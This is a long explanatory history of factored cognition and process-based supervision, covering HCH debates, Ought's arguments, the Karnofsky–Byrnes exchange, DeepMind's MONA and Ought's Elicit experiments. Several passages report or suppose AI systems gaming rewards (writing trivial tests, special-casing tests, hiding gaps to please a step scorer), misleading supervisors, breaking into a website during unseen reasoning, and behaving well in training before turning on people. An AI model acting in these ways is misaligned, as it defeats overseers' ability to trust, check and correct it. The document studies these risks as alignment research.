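Shah thought a tree of helpers would differ from a bureaucracy in several ways. People in real organisations often don't share the organisation's goals, whereas the helpers would be copies of one model that is just trying to do its task. Training a thousand employees in an elaborate protocol costs about a thousand times as much as training one, but a model that has learned the protocol can fill every place in the tree. If each helper can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate an organisation with 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰, which could use strategies that no human organisation can.

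Wentworth found the point about protocols convincing, but not the argument about scale. Bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, he thought, and one could defend any failing idea by supposing that it starts to work at some enormous size. Both men also imagined an organisation made of copies of themselves. Shah thought his copies would do much better than he would alone, once they had time to adapt a protocol to their needs. Wentworth thought his would do fine, mainly because the organisation wouldn't end up using many of them.

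Wei Dai pointed out to Wentworth that economists' theories of why large firms exist and why markets fail depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear. Dai was sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth hadn't explained why a group with shared goals and unlimited free labour would still have the problems of real organisations.

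Wentworth answered that people with the same goals still have to find out who knows what and which work is worth doing. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who got on well and weren't competing for credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid a dollar per microcovid (a one-in-a-million chance of infection), and most of the negotiating stopped. Each person could tell from the price how bad a risk was for the others. Dai accepted this, but pointed out that conflicting interests make such prices less accurate, and that a tree with endless free labour can do a lot of detailed negotiation.

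Wentworth also thought that a tree could spread persuasive errors even if everyone in it meant well. Suppose a helper far down the tree ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is compelling enough, each person passes it on. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that one in 100,000 of the million helpers at the bottom of the 1,111,111-person tree writes such a message. Five people have to pass on each of these ten messages before it reaches the top. If an ordinary mistake gets past each person 10% of the time, it has a one in 100,000 chance of reaching the top. If a compelling message gets past each person 90% of the time, about six of the ten will reach the top. The tree therefore selects for messages that people want to repeat, whether or not they are true.

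This is a better argument than the comparison with offices, because it follows from the structure of the tree and doesn't assume anyone has bad intentions. Its strength depends on how well people can tell compelling truths from compelling errors. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but saw no good evidence that it would be enough to make teams useless. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the helpers could run experiments.

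### Lasers and requirements

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who also works on alignment, had seen in engineering teams that ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could. In his experience, they do it by constantly explaining things to one another until they all understand much of the whole. He thought the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

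His reason was that all abstractions are leaky. An abstraction here is a simplified description of one part of a project that people working on other parts rely on, and it leaks when something it leaves out matters. Byrnes had often worked on a project's algorithms, laser specifications, electronics and user requirements all at once, though he wasn't the best person for each. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was to change the algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away when someone realised that the users didn't need quite what the team had thought. A helper who sees only "find a laser that meets this specification" can't discover that the specification should change. The helper in the frog example who had to choose a cell diameter was in the same position.

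One response is to let helpers talk, as in Christiano's later version of HCH, where people in the tree can contact one another directly and share a memory. The person choosing the laser could then ask the person writing the algorithm. Wentworth was more hopeful about such arrangements the more they resembled a society, with small teams, forums and rewards for solving problems. But with each conversation, the helpers gain more of the context that factored cognition was supposed to do without, and a supervisor has more to follow.

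Experiments on people could test some of these claims. Wentworth said that if so much depended on good protocols, testing them on people should be a high priority, and he gave Ought credit for having tried. A fair test would give participants long practice and compare them with people working alone, neither of which Relay did. A similar test could vary how much of a design each engineer sees and measure how quickly the work gets worse as they see less. No experiment on people can reach 2¹⁰⁰ helpers or give them identical minds, so both sides argued those points by analogy until language models could take the helpers' places.

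## 2022: Ought's case for supervising process instead of outcomes

By 2022, language models could do some of the small tasks that Ought had given to volunteers, and the lab was building a research assistant from such tasks. On 6 April, Stuhlmüller and Byun explained the thinking behind it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They wrote that the post contained "almost no new ideas" and gave most of the credit to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind.

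Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that systems built from supervised steps can help with important tasks that have no measurable result, and are safer in the long run because they have no final score to exploit. Once people have settled on one kind of system, they find it hard to switch, especially away from systems trained on results. Nobody knew in 2022 which kind would end up the most powerful, so Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted researchers to push for supervised steps while the question was still open.

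### A world model in name only

Ought's example of an outcome-based system was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without being given the rules. It has three neural networks. The first, h, turns a position into an internal state. The second, g, takes a state and a move and produces the next state. The third, f, takes a state and estimates how good it is and which moves are promising. On a diagram, g looks like a model of the game that someone could inspect to see the program's predictions.

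Training on results doesn't make g readable in that way. After a move a from position x, MuZero's prediction is f(g(h(x), a)). Let φ be any reversible scrambling of the internal state, and replace the three networks with

h\*(x) = φ(h(x))

g\*(s, a) = φ(g(φ⁻¹(s), a))

f\*(s) = f(φ⁻¹(s))

The scramblings cancel, so the new program predicts exactly what the old one did. If a score depends only on the predictions, a readable version and a scrambled one get the same score. The internal state can also leave out anything about the board that doesn't help the program win.

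Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that every neural network is like this to some extent, because training adjusts each layer to improve the whole network's output. A process-based system therefore still has opaque networks inside its steps, but people choose each network's task and train it only on that task.

### Should I take iron?

People often trust a result because they trust the method behind it. Archaeologists can't go back to see when the first stone tools were made, but they can date the sediment around the tools using iron-bearing minerals, which preserve a record of the Earth's magnetic field. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

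Stuhlmüller and Byun sketched a similar method for someone wondering whether to take iron supplements. The person first specifies the kind of supplement and the benefit they hope for, then searches for papers. For each study, they ask whether it addresses the question in people like them, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. They discard any study that fails and summarise the rest. If no studies remain, they relax the question and search again.

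Randomised trials measure outcomes, so this method uses results. It is still process-based because nobody trains the system on whether its advice worked or whether the person liked it. But much of people's trust in such methods comes from earlier results. Engineers also tested the telescope and its parts for years on the ground. In a field with no record of which methods work, such as making superhuman AI safe, an orderly procedure deserves less trust. One reader of the post worried that people don't have the right procedures to give models, and that a fixed procedure could limit what a model can do.

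Factored cognition supplies the training data. If the search finds 200 papers, asking the three questions about each one produces 600 small judgments. A person can demonstrate many of these in minutes, and someone else can check them. The final advice, by contrast, provides only one result to learn from, perhaps years later. A system could also learn to choose the steps itself, since splitting up a task is another subtask. But a split that looks reasonable can hide a serious mistake, as it did in the frog example.

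Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two extremes. The table condenses their examples.

| System | Outcome-based | Process-based | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Train the whole ranking on users' ratings | Split "Is this result trustworthy?" into questions, such as whether the author is an expert, and train a model for each | Keep the questions, but set their weights from users' ratings |
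| Question answering | Train one network to turn questions into answers | Train separate models to write searches, pick extracts and summarise, each on human examples or feedback | Keep the separate models, but learn whatever searches lead to highly rated answers |
| Business adviser | Train on the returns from past decisions | Imitate decisions that a well-informed supervisor approves beforehand | Imitate those decisions, but use predicted returns to choose between similar ones |

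OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model that searched the web before answering, was their example of the middle way to answer questions.

### No final score to cheat on

The first benefit Stuhlmüller and Byun claimed for supervising process was help with long tasks. They wanted AI to forecast the effects of vaccines over decades, and to assist with AI policy and alignment research. Developers can more easily collect results for tasks such as persuading people in short conversations, keeping them watching videos or designing toxic molecules. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that AI would get much better at these tasks while people still lacked help with the long ones.

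But supervising steps may not be the only way to train models on long-term questions. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes replacing one long-term forecast with a chain of short-term ones that people can check soon after the model answers. This would still train the model on results, and it works only if developers keep control of the scores until at least the last forecast. It also helps less with policy advice, which even a long wait can't fully test.

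The other benefit was safety, because Ought still worried about systems that learn to look good instead of being good. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that, under strong optimisation, a higher score plausibly goes with a worse result by default, and that nobody can tell beforehand at what point results will start getting worse.

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought a system might avoid this if people understood each part's role and had good arguments that the part would fulfil it. Training would then never push any part to raise the final score. They called this "safety by construction". They also wanted to limit how much hidden computation each part could do, because they were most worried about models that could develop whole branches of science that people can't follow.

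But a supervisor's approval of a step is also a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows how this can go wrong with a process reward model, a model that scores each step of a solution. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the reward for a step can be

r = log q

where q is the estimated probability that the step is correct. Say an honest step admits a gap in the argument and gets q = 0.7, while a confident step hides the gap and gets 0.95. The rewards are −0.36 and −0.05, so training favours hiding the gap. The textbook warns that a model trained this way may learn to "sound correct while becoming less reliable". *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns that models can exploit systematic flaws in the scorer.

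Supervising steps is therefore safer only if people, or models standing in for them, make fewer exploitable mistakes about steps than about whole answers. That is plausible for a question like "Is this a randomised trial?" but less so for the step that weighs conflicting trials against each other. Ought's film-review judges saw one step at a time and still tended to believe arguments for false claims.

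### Two attractors

The post describes both kinds of system as attractors, meaning they are hard to leave once established. Outcome-based training is the stronger attractor. A team may start with parts that have clear roles and then measure the whole system's performance. Tuning all the parts together will almost always improve measured performance, but the parts can then lose their roles, like the summariser that drifts into writing slanted summaries.

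Stuhlmüller and Byun suggested that an advanced process-based system could protect itself from this. One part would propose changes and explain the reasons for them. Another would check the proposals and reject any change that left a component without a clear role, even if the change improved results. They admitted that this made the pull towards process look much narrower. It protects only individual systems, and it needs a fairly sharp line between parts with and without a clear role, but tuning can blur a role gradually through many changes that each look harmless.

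One reader asked why the people maintaining a system would add such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to improve its results. Stuhlmüller and Byun's scheme doesn't resolve this problem, because whoever can add the rule can also remove it. The reader thought cost was a better reason for keeping parts separate. A company building a robot arm could train one network to go straight from camera images to movements, or it could combine a general vision network with a general movement network and share their training cost with many other products.

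This has partly happened, since many companies now build products on the same few language models. Sharing a model preserves the boundary between the model and the rest of the product, but it doesn't preserve the meaning of the steps inside the model. The reader had already wondered whether fine-tuned language models were as safe as process-based systems or only as safe as outcome-based ones.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that outcome-based systems had historically won, which they called "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, but end-to-end training replaced them, and by 2022 nobody knew how to make the structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better tools for training on results than for collecting feedback on steps. They argued that process-based systems were nevertheless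 ahead, because most software used little machine learning, and used it mainly for small jobs such as ranking search results. This lead was weak because it depended on how little people had automated so far.

Ought hoped that trouble with early advanced systems would make the case for supervising steps obvious. Organisations with the most at stake would then switch, provided somebody had already worked out how to build good process-based systems. This is a reason to do the research even if you expect outcome-based training to win most of the market.

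Another reader doubted that modular systems stay easy to understand as they grow. If they knew a trained system's target and training environment, they expected to predict its behavior better than that of an equally capable program with several thousand hand-written lines. Programs can also search automatically for inputs that break a trained system. If the reader is right, people should spend their limited time on specifying the target more carefully.

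Simple parts can combine in complicated ways, and a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact badly. But knowing a system's target helps less when the system could have earned the same training scores either by doing the task or by fooling the rater, because these two strategies may lead to very different behavior in a new situation. When a system has separate parts, people can at least look for the one at fault. This isn't always easy, and 41 Relay players never found their faulty line.

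### A shell game

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, described a simpler scheme that doesn't require small steps. Developers ask an AI for a plan and reward it for whether the plan makes sense and looks good to people, never for how the plan works out. Karnofsky argued that this removes much of the incentive to manipulate the world unnoticed, because the AI has only the person reading the plan left to manipulate.

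Steven Byrnes, who had criticised factored cognition for relying on leaky abstractions, at first found such proposals frustrating. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, imagined an AI working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The AI alternates between thinking and printing a step. The printouts alone look like a sensible process, but each is the outcome of thinking that nobody can see, so Byrnes felt that calling the system process-based was "almost a shell game".

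In a long comment thread with Karnofsky, Byrnes pointed out that a step could be almost any size. It could be GPT-3's pass through 96 layers to produce a fragment of text, or three days of work by an autonomous agent before its owner checks a bank balance. Karnofsky answered, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, that the time between checks mattered but was a separate issue from whether supervisors rate the reasoning or the result. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) expresses the interval between checks as a number k, where a trainer learns whether every k-th step was valid. If k is as large as the number of steps in the task, the trainer can learn only from the final outcome.

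In the version Karnofsky defended, the AI thinks for a limited time, acts, and repeats. Now and then, supervisors stop it before it acts, have it suggest a few alternatives, and train it towards the one that looks best. They never find out how any of the suggestions would have turned out. The AI might still do something harmful, but training wouldn't reward a harmful action for succeeding.

Byrnes found a gap in this. An AI that can use the internet while it thinks might break into a website to read a textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, then use what it learned to propose a better first step. When the supervisors reward that step, they also reward the break-in. Karnofsky suggested barring the AI from using a browser while it generates the alternatives. In the version Byrnes eventually wrote up, the AI has no contact with people or the live internet during any period of thinking that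 training can reinforce.

With that restriction, Byrnes agreed that the method solves a real problem. An AI can no longer get away with a small harmful act, earn a reward for it and gradually learn to do worse. But it still learns to make its proposals look better than they are, and perhaps to mislead the people checking them. Karnofsky thought this kind of dishonesty was unlikely to lead to an AI takeover, and Byrnes tentatively agreed.

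Byrnes worried more about an AI that behaves perfectly throughout training and then turns on people when it gets the chance. Training it to think well also teaches it to plan, invent strategies and predict how its supervisors will react. Its rewards depend on what supervisors expect to happen, and those expectations are related to what will actually happen, so it may come to care about the future beyond its next rating. Supervising its proposals wouldn't reveal this until it was too late.

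Ought's version deals with hidden thinking by keeping it short. Byrnes set that version aside, but said that if each step allowed only a little hidden thinking, he would no longer worry about a sudden betrayal but would doubt that the AI could do much useful work. This is the central difficulty for Ought, because its safety argument needs small steps, which are useful only if hard thinking can be divided. Karnofsky's scheme doesn't depend on dividing hard thinking, but it leaves far more of the thinking unsupervised.

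### Proposals the judge wouldn't have made

Byrnes also thought the method would make powerful AI much less capable, perhaps useless. He compared such an AI to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that their boss will send them to heaven or hell based on how good the email looks. Even a lazy employee cares a little about what happens after an email goes out, but this one cares only about the boss's opinion, so keeping the project on course depends entirely on the boss's judgement.

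In one of his examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. That could be an excellent question, but someone who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The judge also has to pick out the useful proposal from perhaps a million that look similar. If the judge mistakenly approves 1% of the useless ones (an invented rate), about 10,000 will pass. To do better, the judge might have to redo much of the project. Ought's isolated helpers had a similar problem, but here the supervisor is the one who lacks context.

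An AI's requests for information are especially hard to judge. Byrnes imagined an AI that asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it isn't sure how to calculate a legal limit, when it may already know how. Unless people can inspect what the AI knows, they can reward only the requests that seem useful to them.

An AI supervised on its process also couldn't learn to use strategies whose value its judges fail to see. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A judge who rated the move before the outcome was known would have marked it down. But people can often recognise a better idea than they could have had themselves, particularly if someone explains it, so a supervised AI could still exceed its judges.

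Byrnes assumed that powerful AI would rely heavily on reinforcement learning, as he thinks human brains do, and said his conclusions might not apply to language models. He also suspected that good counterarguments existed and that he hadn't looked hard enough for them. He thought process-based supervision might not make the AI of 2023 any less capable, and might even make it more capable.

### Approval without hindsight

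Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, later tested the idea in experiments. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, found that rating every step isn't enough if training still adds the ratings together. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its own reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. Under MONA, an action counts only for

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

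where rᴵ is its immediate reward and rᴬ is a supervisor's estimate of how useful it will be later.

One of the tasks used to test MONA had two steps, in which a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. Suppose a supervisor rates thorough tests 1.0 and trivial tests 0.9. The model's program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests always, and a pass earns 1 point. The expected total is 1.6 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the supervisor's ratings of the tests, so it favours thorough ones. In the actual experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests, and MONA avoided this using the same supervisor ratings.

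MONA doesn't stop a model from cheating within one step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that in some cases the model wrote a program with a separate rule for each test instead of solving the problem. A series of steps that each look best to the supervisor might still end in disaster. MONA also gives up good strategies that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

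A reader of their post asked whether such training would produce actions that fool the judges. Shah replied that this depended on the kind of failure, and that a weak AI booking a restaurant table would probably be inefficient rather than useless. A careless supervisor might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking the booking link. He added that in this setting he would let the supervisor see the immediate effect of each click, which is sensible but reintroduces a little outcome feedback.

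Farquhar and colleagues insist that, for longer tasks, approval must not come from working backwards from results. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach by training a model to judge individual steps from whether whole attempts succeeded, so people don't have to label the steps. In Ought's terms this is outcome-based training, even though it produces ratings of steps. The paper warns that these ratings are less reliable when success is only loosely connected to whether each step was correct, as it often is in the policy decisions and long-range forecasts that Ought wanted to improve.

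## 2019 to 2026: Ought's own language-model systems and the Elicit company

In 2019, while its human participants were still judging answers about album reviews, Ought began testing whether a language model could do some of the work of splitting questions into smaller ones. Ought wanted to estimate how soon models could replace its participants, and to keep its research on people relevant to what a model would need. William Saunders, who joined as an intern in May 2019, led this work with GPT-2.

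### Two searches and a split

One project used Complex Web Questions, a public set of questions that take more than one search to answer. For example, to find out what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*, a system has to learn that the actress is Ellen DeGeneres, then look up her part in the film, Dory. In Ought's system, GPT-2 wrote the subquestions, Google answered them, and the system combined the results. By October 2019 it answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

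Such a system can fail at any stage. If it split questions well two-thirds of the time, and each of two searches also succeeded two-thirds of the time, it would answer only (2/3)³, or about 30%, of questions correctly.

The other project used estimation questions, such as the one about the frog and another about how much all the world's beards weigh. On questions that GPT-2 hadn't seen in training, its steps matched a person's 15% of the time. Matching is a harsh test because there is often more than one sensible way to split an estimate. GPT-2 could learn from the examples only after Ought put them into a rigid format, with a separate line for each part and one for the formula.

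Ought also estimated how much more data it would need. In many areas of machine learning, halving a model's error takes k times as many examples, where k depends on the task. If k were 10, for example, cutting the error to a quarter would take 100 times as many examples. Ought's estimates of k helped it settle on the rigid format. It called the results of both projects "initial (weak) evidence" that training general-purpose language models to split up tasks might work.

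### From forecasts to papers

Elicit began in 2020 as a tool for forecasters. A user could split a question into parts, attach notes to each, and enter rough probabilities, which Elicit turned into a curve. Ought chose forecasting because many decisions depend on comparing two forecasts. For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertisements needs to forecast its revenue with and without them.

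At first, users did nearly all of the thinking. Ought planned for Elicit to learn from the steps they recorded, then suggest factors, and eventually suggest whole decompositions for them to accept or reject. By December 2020, Ought was adding GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, to Elicit. In *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, Ought invited LessWrong readers to teach the model "actions" by giving it a few examples. One existing action split a vague query into more concrete subquestions, and others searched for datasets or think tank publications.

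Ought then moved away from forecasting. While building forecasting software, the team had found that the hard part of many questions was the research behind the forecast. Elicit became a tool for reviewing scientific papers, which also gave Ought a task that people already had methods for.

According to an OECD chapter, after a user picks out useful papers, Elicit looks through everything those papers cite and every later paper that cites them. Researchers often do this by hand and soon have more papers than they can read.

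Reading papers proved harder to automate than finding them. When GPT-3 summarised an abstract, it sometimes added claims that weren't there. In 2022 Stuhlmüller wrote that Ought had reduced such misrepresentations to about 10%, mostly by training on good examples, but that this was "obviously still unacceptable". The possible remedies he listed included splitting up the checking, having models debate, and taking votes among models trained on different data.

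### Recipes

In September 2022, Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), the software it used to build these systems, along with a tutorial, in *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models*. A programmer writes a "recipe", a program that splits a task and sends the pieces to a language model. ICE records every piece and displays the run as a tree, in which the programmer can open any step to see its exact input and output text.

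*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) teaches programmers to write recipes. The same recipe can run with answers from a model, from a person typing at the keyboard, or from a person who starts from the model's suggestion. This made it easy to replace Ought's volunteers with GPT-3 one step at a time.

One recipe, in Ought's *Recursive amplification*, implements a small version of Christiano's tree with a language model at every node. Its example question is what effect creatine has on cognition. If the model always suggested four subquestions, a run with two levels of subquestions would take 26 calls to the model, five to write the subquestions and 21 to answer all the questions.

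The models also had the same difficulties as the volunteers. In the basic recipe, a model answering a subquestion doesn't see the question it is meant to help with. The recipe also has the model answer all the subquestions at once, so no answer can influence what to ask next. The tutorial sets both problems as exercises.

Another recipe has two copies of the model debate whether to legalise all drugs. In the sample debate, one copy argues that all drugs have been legal in Portugal since 2001. In fact, Portugal had only decriminalised possession for personal use. The other copy doesn't correct the error and answers that crime will rise anyway. In this sample, GPT-3 followed the form of a debate but didn't do the checking that makes a debate useful to a judge.

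### Was there a placebo?

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described how Ought improved Elicit's answers with these tools. They repeated five steps:

1. Split the task in the simplest workable way.
2. Run the program on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
3. Compare its answers with the correct ones.
4. Open the failed runs in ICE and find the step that went wrong.
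5. Improve that step, for example by splitting it further or rewriting the instructions, and run the program again.

Their most detailed example concerns randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups, called arms, by chance. One arm may receive a placebo, which looks like the real treatment but lacks the active ingredient. Readers often want to know whether a trial used one, because participants who know which treatment they are getting may behave or report differently. The program had to determine whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it.

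Elicit's existing method ranked a paper's paragraphs with a small model and gave only the top one to a version of GPT-3. It correctly identified whether a placebo was used in 34 of 48 test trials, or 71%. A program that always answered "no placebo" would have scored 58%, because only 20 of the trials used a placebo. All 14 errors were missed placebos, and in ten of those cases the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of one.

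Reppert and colleagues responded by giving the program two ways of reaching an answer. The first works as a careful reader would, identifying the trial's arms, working out what each received, and checking whether any of those treatments looks like a placebo. The second checks separately whether each paragraph shows that the trial used a placebo, then combines the answers.

One of the papers reports a trial in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania, where researchers gave young children in some communities an antibiotic, azithromycin, and those in others a placebo. To find the trial's arms, the program compared the paper's paragraphs in pairs. It ranked paragraph 12, which describes how the researchers assigned communities, above paragraph 7, which is about earlier efforts against an eye disease. From the highest-ranked paragraphs, the model identified two arms, "Azithromycin" and "Placebo", and found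 that the placebo was the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle. It concluded that one arm looked like a placebo.

The program's next question was whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The model's answer was yes, although it had just described the bottles as identical. Because participants who can tell aren't really receiving a placebo, the program changed its conclusion to "Unclear".

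The paragraph method worked better. The model concluded that the trial had used a placebo from a paragraph describing the placebo as "bottled and labeled identically to azithromycin". A fixed rule combined "Unclear" from the first method with "Yes" from the paragraph method and returned "Yes", which was correct.

ICE makes this mistake easy to see, and splitting the work into separate calls also makes it possible to tell whether the mistake affected the answer. The final rule receives only the two verdicts, so nothing else in the run can have affected its answer. If one model had written out all of this reasoning before answering, nobody could be sure that the answer depended on it. In a comment on another proposal for supervising written reasoning, Stuhlmüller gave this uncertainty as a reason for using separate steps that don't share the larger context.

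### Where the improvement came from

The final program classified 47 of the 48 trials correctly. The table compares Elicit's original method with the best program for each main task.

| Task | Test set | Original method | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 trials | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 trials | 25% | 65% |
| Did participants follow the treatment plan? | 135 arms | 53% | 70% |
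| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 questions | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but nearly all of the first came from asking about every paragraph, and almost none came from the reasoning about arms. Reppert and colleagues looked through the runs and found that the azithromycin mistake was typical. Whenever the program classified an arm as looking like a placebo, it also flagged that participants might be able to tell, and answered "Unclear".

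A much simpler program did almost as well. It answered "no placebo" if the paper contained a phrase such as "open-label", meaning that everyone knows who gets which treatment. Otherwise, it answered "placebo" if the paper contained that word. It got 45 of the 48 trials right (94%), two fewer than the program that made many calls to a language model.

Ought had picked the placebo question partly because it was easy, so this result doesn't show that keywords would work elsewhere. They worked poorly for describing the placebo. Taking the first sentence with the right word gave a good description in only 2 of 20 trials, compared with 13 for the language-model program, because the details are often spread over several paragraphs. But the success on classification is weak evidence for factored cognition, since a keyword search involves no reasoning to divide.

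Reppert and colleagues also tried pasting as much of each paper as possible into a single request. This did no better than Elicit's original method on classification, at 69%, and only slightly better on description, at 30%. But the version of GPT-3 they used was limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), or about 3,000 words, including its answer, so a whole paper often wouldn't have fit. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of using the full text. Later models can process a long paper in a single request.

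### A surprising sentence

The question of whether participants followed the treatment plan is harder, because papers describe this in many ways. The papers gave this information for only 56 of the 135 arms, so answering "not mentioned" every time would have scored about 59%, better than the original method's 53%. In most of its errors, that method had picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer.

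The best fix was to ask how surprised the language model would be by a particular sentence. The program shows the model a paragraph and a question, followed by "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt." If p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the model gives to the sentence's t tokens, the paragraph's score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

A paragraph about laboratory equipment might score 0.9 because the sentence fits it well, while one reporting that 14 people dropped out might score 0.5. The program keeps the paragraphs with low scores and bases its answer on them. This raised the share of relevant paragraphs it found from 9% to 76%, and the share of correct answers from 53% to 61%.

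Reppert and colleagues then tried adding more steps. In one, the model reread the chosen paragraphs together and discarded those that weren't needed, and in another it added missing context to each paragraph in square brackets. Each step reduced accuracy to 54%. The improvement to 70% came from showing the model a few answers written by people, which taught it, for instance, to include numbers when a paper gave them.

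These results suggest that reading more of the paper and giving good examples helps more than splitting the task more finely. An additional step can correct an earlier mistake or introduce a new one, and the steps that added or removed context did more harm than good here.

The same method also performed best on QASPER, a public dataset of questions that experts in natural language processing wrote about papers in their field. Finding the right paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding example answers raised it to 69%. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because Ought had developed the method on a different subject, medical trials. But Ought's theory requires breaking a hard question into easier ones, and this method only chooses paragraphs and answers the question from them.

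### An answer key for every step

Ought presented all this as process supervision, and people designed and inspected the steps, but they also had the correct answers in all three case studies. Two contractors wrote an answer for each question about a trial, and an Ought employee compared the answers and often had to change them substantially. Developers then kept or rejected a new step largely based on how it affected the final score.

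This is outcome feedback, applied to the program's design instead of the model's parameters. It explains how a step that was regularly wrong could remain in the final placebo program. Once the other method had raised the score to 98%, the developers had little reason to fix the question about whether participants could tell the trial arms apart. A supervisor who judged each step on its own performance would have rejected that step regardless of the program's overall score.

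Design by score is still much safer than end-to-end training. A developer makes perhaps a few dozen changes, each for a reason they could explain, while training makes a huge number of small adjustments that nobody reads. A developer can also reject a step that improves the score in a suspicious way. But the method needs known answers, and Ought had argued for supervising process because the most important questions, such as those about policy, don't have them. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged this, listing supervision without known answers as a separate kind in which people can judge a process only by its logic and consistency.

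They also expected outcome-based training to eventually "crush" process supervision unless somebody built better tools for it. They hoped language models would take over the whole loop of designing the steps, finding the errors and repairing the program, while people could still inspect how it worked.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

Later in 2023, Ought's team returned to factored evaluation, with language models as the judges. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, wanted to catch hallucinations, which they defined as claims that the supplied sources don't support, even if the claims happen to be true. Their program splits a summary into claims and has a model estimate the probability that each is correct. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the summary's score is

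P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and the program rejects summaries whose score is too low. A summary with ten claims at 95% each scores 60%, and one with 20 such claims scores 36%. The formula treats mistakes as independent, so it penalises long summaries even when every sentence looks sound.

George and Stuhlmüller tested the program on 4,000 summaries from HaluEval, a public benchmark in which some summaries contain a subtle false statement. With ChatGPT as the judge, the program was right 71.2% of the time. Accuracy was 63.3% when ChatGPT listed and checked all the claims in a single response, so using separate calls raised accuracy by about eight percentage points. An earlier method that had ChatGPT reason before judging the whole summary had reached 61.2%.

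Dividing the work hardly helped the stronger GPT-4, which scored 76.2% with the work divided and 75.5% when it reasoned about the whole summary at once. The difference is 28 summaries out of 4,000, small enough to be chance. The comparison between the two models is imperfect because their programs estimated probabilities differently. But it suggests that dividing the work may compensate for a weakness that better models don't have, which would count against Ought's first bet.

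The program was more useful for correcting errors. George and Stuhlmüller took 200 questions that people had asked Elicit and had models summarise eight abstracts for each. The program checked every sentence that cited a paper against the cited abstracts. It then gave the model a list of the unsupported sentences, with reasons, and asked it to revise the summary. One summary had credited a 2002 paper with finding that certain family doctors got shorter waiting times for their patients. The abstract said only that the paper investigated whether they did.

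GPT-4's summaries averaged 1.26 reported hallucinations before revision and 0.69 afterwards. For Anthropic's Claude 2, the average fell from 2.32 to 1.43. George and Stuhlmüller checked about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all the verdicts that a claim was supported, but with only 66% of the verdicts that one was unsupported. They therefore estimated that the true number of hallucinations was two-thirds of the reported number, which for GPT-4 meant 0.84 before revision and 0.46 afterwards.

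When they simply asked GPT-4 to find its own false claims and revise the summary, the number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13. This is better evidence for dividing the work than the benchmark is, because the undivided version raised the count. But the same method listed the errors and counted them after the revision. A model could lower the count by rewording a sentence until it passed the check, and the manual check doesn't show how often that happened.

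Checking a summary sentence by sentence also can't reveal what it leaves out. If seven studies find that a drug works and one large trial finds that it doesn't, a summary that mentions only the seven can pass every check. Ought's film-review judges had trouble with missing links for the same reason.

Human checkers weren't an obvious alternative for finding unsupported claims. When Elicit gave the task to contractors without specialist training, they agreed with one another only 38% of the time. George and Stuhlmüller wrote that they themselves would probably have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's comments.

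### Was this still alignment research?

One person wrote on the EA Forum that Elicit, a tool for reading papers, seemed "really cool" but didn't feel very related to alignment. Stuhlmüller answered that Elicit was a test of whether a system made of understandable steps could keep up with one trained end to end, and that it could make AI more helpful for work such as policy research. In 2022 Stuhlmüller expanded this answer into a longer account of Elicit for the same forum.

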